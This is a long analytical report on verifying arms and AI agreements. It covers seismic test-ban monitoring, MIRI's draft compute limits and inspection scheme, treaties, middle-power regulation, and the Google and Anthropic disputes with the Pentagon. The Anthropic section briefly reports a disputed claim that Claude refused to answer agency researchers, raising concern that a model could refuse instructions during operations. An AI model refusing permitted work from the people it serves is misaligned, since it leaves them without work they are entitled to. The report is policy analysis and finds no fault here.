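Sweden had more success with a group that had no inspection powers. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's proposal in July 1976 to study how countries could work together to detect and identify underground nuclear tests. The group was still working 15 years later, when a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991) covered its 32nd session, but there was still no treaty banning underground tests for it to monitor.

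An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slip past each other, so they produce different mixes of waves. These waves cross borders, so a station in Norway could record a test in Soviet Kazakhstan without Soviet permission. The experts could develop their methods without access to the test sites, using good instruments in many countries and a common way to share the readings. Norway, a NATO member, supported the work. *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993), from the Norwegian seismic array NORSAR, describes shared data and analysis as a principal tool for verifying a ban.

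The group tested its methods in three large trials. According to Ringdal (1996), the last one began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's monitoring system combines seismic stations with sensors that detect sound waves in the air and oceans and radioactive traces in the air. Ringdal considered the seismic part the best developed, largely because of the group's work. NORSAR reports that the network now has about 300 stations worldwide. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty is not in force because it still lacks ratification from nine required states, including the United States, China and Russia.

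The group deserves limited credit for the end of testing, since the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the final trial began. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) makes the more modest claim that the group kept the idea of a full ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Once governments wanted a treaty, they could negotiate it in under three years because much of the technical work was already done.

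Having a neutral chairman helped. Ola Dahlman of Sweden led the group from 1982 to 1996 and headed the treaty organisation's working group on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. But scientists from both blocs took part, and each could check the analysis against the recordings. In Kydd's models the parties have to trust the mediator, whereas anyone with the same data could correct a seismologist who misread a signal.

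### An offer from six leaders

In October 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, known as the Five Continent Peace Initiative, asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests for 12 months. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that they were ready to help arrange verification through third parties if that was the obstacle. The Soviet Union had already begun its own moratorium that August.

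The six countries made a detailed offer at Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986) contains the full text in Spanish. For a first year, they would help set up temporary seismic stations at the test sites in Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, with five to eight linked stations around each. These could detect explosions far smaller than a kiloton. Observers from the six countries would also work at 20 to 30 existing stations in each superpower, to make sure operators handled the instruments properly and reported all the data.

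The plan acknowledged that a large underground cavity or loose rock could muffle an explosion, and that monitors might mistake a shallow earthquake or a big chemical blast for a nuclear test. The six therefore offered to take part in on-site inspections of such events. All eight governments would have received the test-site data.

No joint moratorium followed. On 18 August Gorbachev announced another extension of the Soviet moratorium, published in German as *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR* (1986). Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review* records that the United States had refused to join. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The Reagan administration argued that it needed tests to keep its arsenal reliable, so better proof of Soviet compliance would probably not have changed its mind. A neutral inspector can resolve distrust between rivals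 only if both want the restraint.

Moscow had also found a second way to show good faith. A month before the Ixtapa meeting, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) endorsed an agreement between Soviet and American scientists to monitor seismic activity near both countries' nuclear test sites. The American partner was a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose seismologists began recording near Semipalatinsk that summer. The Soviet leadership had admitted scientists from the rival country, whose findings were likely to carry more weight in Washington than those of a neutral state.

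### What an AI inspector would have to check

The verification scheme in MIRI's 2025 draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence starts with chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared site. Members would submit a register of these clusters, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

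The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. The table below uses MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to show how quickly a secret cluster could reach that limit. The last column gives MIRI's judgement of how hard such a site would be to find. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

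| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach the limit | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Exempt from monitoring |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Relatively easy |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Easy |

The largest data centres are the closest AI equivalent to an underground nuclear test. Satellite images can show their buildings, power lines and waste heat, so a state with good imagery can look for them without permission. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that each power could detect from outside, and an AI agreement could also cover only sites that outsiders can find. But 1,000 hidden chips could perform more than eight times the banned number of operations in 100 days.

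Hiding would also get easier as algorithms improved. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 100 chips could match today's four-month run in about four days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, which is much more intrusive than recording earthquakes.

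After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to work out what its chips are doing. Power use, heat and network traffic offer clues about whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, but MIRI thinks reliable checks would need people and equipment inside. Inspectors could install cameras and sensors, or rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are enough for running a model but not for training a large one. Chips that reliably report their own use to a distant inspector might take another two to five years to develop.

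Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. The developer would submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began. Officials from the agreement's technical body could then test the finished model to see whether the limits needed tightening. Other members might get a summary of the results but would not get access to the model.

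Neutral staff would be well suited to this testing because they could question a model without copying it or learning every detail of how its developer made it. But a government could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere, so the tests can be no more reliable than the checks on chips and training.

### Who would inspect under the draft

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and they would receive everything the technical body learned. MIRI expects each government to suspect the other of hiding chips and to insist on doing its own verification. A neutral inspector's report would therefore add to each government's own intelligence rather than replace it.

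A member that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, which is a serious weakness because China or the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Adding neutral members to the AI council would help only if the voting rule changed too, since under the consensus rule each new member would have a veto.

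The rules on inspectors leave more room for neutrals. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit must approve the team, and a Swiss or Singaporean engineer might be easier to agree on than an American or Chinese one. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so a small group of trained people could probably do most of them.

MIRI also mentions, without adopting it, moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a member left the agreement. This would make the host a custodian for both rivals. The host would have to be willing to cut off a great power, strong enough to survive the retaliation, and in control of the hardware. Beijing would have little reason to see Kazakhstan's planned data centres as neutral, for example, because their Nvidia chips need American licences.

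### Joint testing by national institutes

National AI institutes have started to build shared expertise. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its first joint test used Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta. In 2025, institutes including those of Singapore and Britain tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes aimed as much to compare testing methods as to judge the models.

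This work resembles the early trials of the seismic experts, who practised together before any treaty required it. The main difference is that the Geneva group included scientists from both blocs, while China was not among the network's founders. Singapore was a founder, and its 2025 meeting of American and Chinese researchers suggests it could bring the two sides together for joint tests. Washington and Beijing plan to exchange testing methods, which could either give such a group official work or make it unnecessary.

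A neutral-led group could also study verification without access to anyone's secrets. For example, a country could train an open model on its national supercomputer one week and run an existing model the next, while recording power use, heat and network traffic. American and Chinese teams would then try to tell from the recordings in which week the model was trained. If they often got it wrong, negotiators would know that monitoring from outside was not enough. MIRI recommends starting with similar pilot projects that use public information and satellite data.

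### What neutral inspectors lack

Neutral inspectors have no general right to enter American or Chinese AI laboratories. Institutes that test unreleased models usually depend on the developer's consent, which can be withdrawn. Neutral inspectors can already study satellite images of a large data centre, but they need an invitation or a treaty to check anything smaller or to find out what the chips are doing.

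Staff are also scarce. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Most of them work for American or Chinese companies, which pay salaries that a foreign ministry cannot match. Inspectors must be able to recognise a disguised training run, though they don't need to know how to build a frontier model. Sweden developed comparable skills by funding them for decades. The Asan Institute notes that Dahlman spent his whole career at Sweden's defence research institute, so his expertise did not depend on whether a treaty was close.

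Neutrals would need their own chips to test models and rerun samples of declared training. Under MIRI's limits, rerunning 1% of the largest permitted run would take only 16 H100s about a week. Those chips would need about two years to rerun 1% of a run 100 times as large, so inspectors would need far more hardware if an agreement allowed frontier training to continue.

A neutral laboratory could buy enough chips more easily than it could free them from American and Chinese control. Washington could block replacements for Nvidia's chips after an unwelcome finding, and Beijing could do the same with Huawei's. The laboratory could protect itself for a few years by buying both kinds before a dispute began. Running the same test on both would also help it notice if one manufacturer had tampered with its chips.

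## Writing rules without the great powers

Inspectors need an invitation, but any group of states can write a treaty and bring it into force among themselves. Austria, neutral since 1955, has done this more often than most states. Its diplomats drafted the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and helped lead the campaign for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. They now lead the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, so the two bans are a good test of whether a treaty can restrain a state that never signs it.

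### How a treaty can reach outsiders

Stigma is the most familiar way for a treaty to influence states that haven't joined it. When most governments treat a weapon as illegitimate, a state that uses it damages its reputation, and its own officers and voters may turn against the weapon. Good evidence of this would be a state outside the treaty giving up a weapon it still found useful and citing the treaty as a reason. A government's denial that it uses the weapon is weaker evidence, though it suggests that use has become embarrassing.

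Allies and suppliers can apply more tangible pressure. A party to a treaty can refuse to host the banned weapon, and banks in member states can stop lending to its manufacturer. This pressure is working if stocks leave an ally's territory, or if a factory closes while its government still wants the product. In 2008 a group of states banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States did not join, but its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016. Textron blamed falling orders as well as the political climate, so the treaty only partly explains the decision.

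Armies that fight together also need common rules. If a treaty bars most members of a coalition from using a weapon, the coalition can plan more simply without that weapon. A member that has not joined the treaty may then bring its field manuals into line with it, even while its diplomats oppose the treaty. Manuals revised after the treaty, in wording similar to the treaty's, would be evidence of this.

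A country can also join a treaty later, when its politics change, and accept the old text instead of demanding a new one. The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare but ratified it only in 1975. Fifty years would be far too long to wait in a race to superintelligence.

### The mine ban

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

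WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) points out that the United States never ratified the ban but over time stopped laying mines and reduced its stockpile. The stockpile fell from about 10 million mines in the 1990s to about 3 million by 2014. But American forces had last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress stopped exports in 1992. Both happened at least five years before the Ottawa treaty, so it may have reinforced that restraint but did not start it.

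Pressure from allies is easier to trace. The United States removed its mines from Norway, Italy and Spain after those countries joined the ban. Germany and Japan also joined but let American mines stay, because they did not consider the mines to be under their control.

China's stockpile seems to have fallen even further, from an outside estimate of 110 million mines to the fewer than 5 million that China reported in 2014. The early estimate may have been much too high, though, and China had separately accepted the CCW's 1996 rules, which ban mines that detectors cannot find.

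American restraint was also easy to reverse. In 2014 Barack Obama ruled out using the mines outside the Korean peninsula. Trump lifted that limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and the Trump administration dropped it again in December 2025. Biden also sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, although Ukraine is a party to the treaty. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022.

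Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state complete a withdrawal while it is at war. About 97% of the members remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But most of them don't expect an invasion, so their staying is little evidence of how well the ban holds under pressure.

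### The nuclear ban, and why it has done less

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in 2021, and its first review conference was scheduled for November 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The table compares the two bans, using votes and nuclear-ban membership from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

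| | Mine ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | About 161 after the withdrawals | 74 in October 2025 |
| NATO members among them | 26 of 32 (31 before the withdrawals) | None |
| General Assembly vote, December 2025 (for, against, abstaining) | 159, 1, 19 | 119, 45, 12 |
| A non-party's stock | United States: about 10 million mines, later 3 million | China: about 270 warheads in 2017, about 600 in early 2025 |

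The nuclear ban treaty has had some effect on investment. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. No nuclear-armed government is known to have cut its arsenal because of the treaty.

Military value explains most of the difference. By 1997 a rich army could afford to replace anti-personnel mines with sensors, artillery and anti-vehicle mines. Nuclear-armed governments believe that their arsenals prevent invasion or nuclear attack, and they care much more about that protection than about their reputation. The withdrawals from the mine ban fit this explanation, because after 2022 an attack across a land border seemed likely enough to make mines valuable again.

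Alliances widened the gap. Every NATO member except the United States eventually joined the mine ban, so Washington had to deal with allies that had given up the weapon. Those same allies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence and do not want to press Washington to give them up.

### Austria and autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna that 144 states attended. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on Austria's resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly votes in December.

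| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | Due in December |

The first two committee results come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise in the 2024 Assembly vote partly to five states that had not voted yes in committee.

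Support for the resolution has been broad from the start but has hardly grown. The United States voted for it in 2023 and 2024, then against it in 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained. The earlier votes evidently did not create a stigma that made it harder for the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, to vote no.

The 2025 resolution was also cautious. It asked the CCW's members to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and campaigners complained in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that it did not call for immediate treaty talks. The resolution's sponsors included members of both Pax Silica and WAICO, so joining a bloc has not stopped these states from supporting rules that Washington opposes.

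A group of government experts with a Dutch chair agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate, while the United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

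The conference began on 16 November and ran past four in the morning on 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The 128 parties settled on a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters it was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

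Some observers and former officers now want states to prepare a process outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. That is enough for a respectable treaty, but its effect on the United States would depend heavily on which American allies joined, and reports differ on France and Germany, two of the most important. WGCU lists both among at least 50 states that want a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, puts them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among arms developers that prefer a non-binding agreement. If the Romanian report is right, a treaty would lack the allied pressure that the mine ban had.

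Antena 3 also reports that China was open to a new protocol. Beijing may give up little by supporting one, because it has long defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that finds its own target doesn't need that link. A general ban would therefore probably achieve as little as the nuclear ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a narrower ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. Armies would give up less by accepting that. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has only once banned a weapon before armies had used it widely. That was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which few armies needed.

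Even a successful treaty would cover only part of the AI race. A drone can recognise a tank with a small model on a cheap chip, so limits on such weapons would not slow the training of frontier models. The limits might still make each side less afraid of a sudden attack by machines.

### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a softer approach with summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China declined.

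At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China refused. The text had become more specific with each summit, which may have discouraged governments from signing, but relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened.

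Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine did sign. Most of them train or fight alongside American forces, so the principles could still reach the United States through shared practice. An American testing rule or a NATO manual that adopted the principles would be evidence of this, but so far none is public.

The Dutch also sponsor a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, with the United States and Russia voting against it. It provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. A separate resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records a committee vote of 115 to 8, and the full Assembly passed the resolution by 118 to 9. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all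 three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A great power can evidently follow a rule and still vote against a resolution from outsiders that contains it, so votes alone can understate how widely states accept a practice.

### The UN's civilian track

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups.

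The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two Americans and two Chinese experts sit on it. China supports a central UN role in AI governance and has also founded WAICO, a forum it can influence more easily.

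The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Under its founding resolution, the two chairs summarize the meeting, which has no power to set binding rules. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel covers military AI, so they can't deal with the weapons that the rivals fear most. The panel could still give later negotiators an account of the risks written by neither Washington nor Beijing.

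### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Governments can also regulate the AI sold in their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, as frontier models can.

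Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas and eleven cover all four, but only five have more than one provision in each. Only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally requires a developer to test its model, and almost no testing body in the sample has the power to act on what it finds. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to restrict what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can enforce them. Some drafts are stricter, and Schwab and colleagues count Kenya's and Nigeria's among the most demanding for developers.

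Europe's rules matter most for the race because American developers want European customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. But a company can sometimes satisfy a regional law without changing what it does elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns 25 units of profit in a region and faces the hypothetical costs below.

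| Rule in the region | Cost of complying worldwide | Cost of complying only there | Cost of leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra documents | 2 | 1 | 25 | Comply only there |
| A safer model, which needs expensive retraining | 10 | 15 | 25 | Comply worldwide |
| Six months of testing before release | 40 | 12 | 25 | Release late only there |

A region's AI rule affects models sold elsewhere only when building a separate model for the region would cost more than selling one safer model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite a disagreement among researchers over whether European rules have this effect. Some argue that firms can give Europe better paperwork without changing the model they sell everywhere. Others reply that the European code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will follow them worldwide.

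The rule in the last row would slow the race if developers applied it everywhere, but they would lose too much from the slowdown to do that. AI products have already launched late in Europe, mainly because of privacy law. Meta launched its AI assistant there in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch, and development in California continued during the delay.

### Capri's alliance and its critics

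Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, wants middle powers to write safety rules together. His article for the Asia Research Institute proposes a coalition with a European core and important roles for Australia, Canada and Japan. India could join later. The members would agree on common rules, transparency and shared testing. He suggests an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. The new institution would hire staff who understand frontier AI and pay them accordingly.

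Some groundwork for international AI rules exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, has signatories as far away as Canada and Japan. But Schwab and colleagues note that no state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in negotiating it. The United States and China both signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023.

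By Capri's own figures, the United States and China had more than 70% of the world's AI investment in 2025, 61% of its AI talent and 80% of its breakthrough research. If a coalition of other countries adopted strict limits on training, the limits would mostly restrict laboratories that were already far behind.

Anton Leicht wants middle powers to build or secure access to frontier AI. In work that Schwab and colleagues discuss, he argues that international rules cannot bind an American government that regards control over AI development as a strategic necessity. The EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Alex Karp, who runs the American defence software company Palantir, goes further. Capri says he believes AI safety simply means victory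 for America and its allies.

Karp has a commercial interest in the rivalry, as Capri points out, but Leicht's objection is harder to dismiss. The coalition could overcome it only with something the leading developers need. Europe has customers, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control machines, materials and memory. But Capri's plan relies on persuasion, and he accepts that most members run their critical infrastructure on American technology, so threats would be awkward.

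His proposal may be more useful as preparation for a crisis. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of its work, Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. Shared tests and a common format for reporting incidents would then save time, as the seismic experts' work did in the 1990s. Middle powers could agree on both now, without first deciding which AI abilities to ban.

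## AI companies that refuse a side, a customer or a safety agreement

Companies build the AI systems that middle powers regulate, and they too can refuse a side, a customer or a safety agreement. A developer has something like a chokepoint for as long as no other model is as good as its own. But a company is in a weaker position than a state, because its own government can shut it out of contracts, restrict its exports or try to force it to supply its technology, and its competitors usually want the business it turns down.

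### How long one refusal delays the buyer

If one developer refuses a buyer, the buyer can wait for another to catch up. The refusal therefore delays the buyer by about as long as the next willing supplier lags behind the refuser, or by the time it takes to switch suppliers if that is longer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a capability index. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. By this measure, a buyer who could not get the best model would typically wait less than two months for a better one.

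The seven weeks are a rough guide, because Epoch counts models, not companies. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 both replaced other OpenAI models (o1-mini and o3-pro), so a buyer OpenAI had refused would have waited longer in both cases. But many buyers don't need the best model and could switch at once.

Open models limit the delay even if every company with a closed model refuses. Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed one by four months on average between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one to count as catching up. The average gap was 8 index points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

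If the company that refuses a buyer keeps improving its models, the buyer stays equally far behind for as long as the refusal lasts. That gap could matter in a close contest between armies, but it doesn't stop the buyer from advancing.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automatically find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

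A week later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google also said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue, so it was refusing a type of work while remaining an American supplier.

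The Pentagon had about nine months to find replacements before Google's contract ended. Palantir had reportedly taken over a central role by the end of 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also received Maven work. Other companies could also build software to recognise objects in video, so Google's departure probably caused almost no delay. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

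In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis partly justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should hold. That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. The protest kept Google out of some weapons work for several years, but it might also have eased the rivalry that Google later gave as one of its reasons for returning.

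### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a harder test because the military already depended on its model, Claude. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department widely uses Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

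In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI, since agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because today's models were too unreliable to run them, but he thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

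The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. On this account, the dispute was about whether a supplier's contract could set limits beyond those in law. The department objected to such limits, but Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the law alone.

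Officials have also described the restrictions as much broader than Amodei did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker that quotes the interview at length.

Anthropic was still not neutral between the United States and China. In his statement, Amodei supports defeating "our autocratic adversaries" and strict export controls on chips. He says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Refusing the United States two uses gave Beijing no reason to feel safer, since Anthropic refused to supply China at all.

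### How the government answered

The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority over a company's other work. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

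On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter that followed was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left most of Anthropic's customers unaffected.

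The department had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and again in August, when she ruled the broader ban unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the ban "unlawful retaliation". The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and she found no such risk.

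In April, the appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. That decision rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers interference by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore thought the department needed no evidence of hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malice too.

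The department had a serious argument that soldiers could die if a model refused an instruction during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations, so the two sides disagree about the facts as well as the law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also held that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

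On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

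If the September ruling stands, it will affect other companies that set limits on their models. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a power usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now be used against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

### How much the refusal delayed the Pentagon

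Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier. The table compares Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, with possible replacements. It uses Epoch's scores from June 2026 and converts score differences into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

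| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Behind Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.6 | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 155.9 | Not behind |
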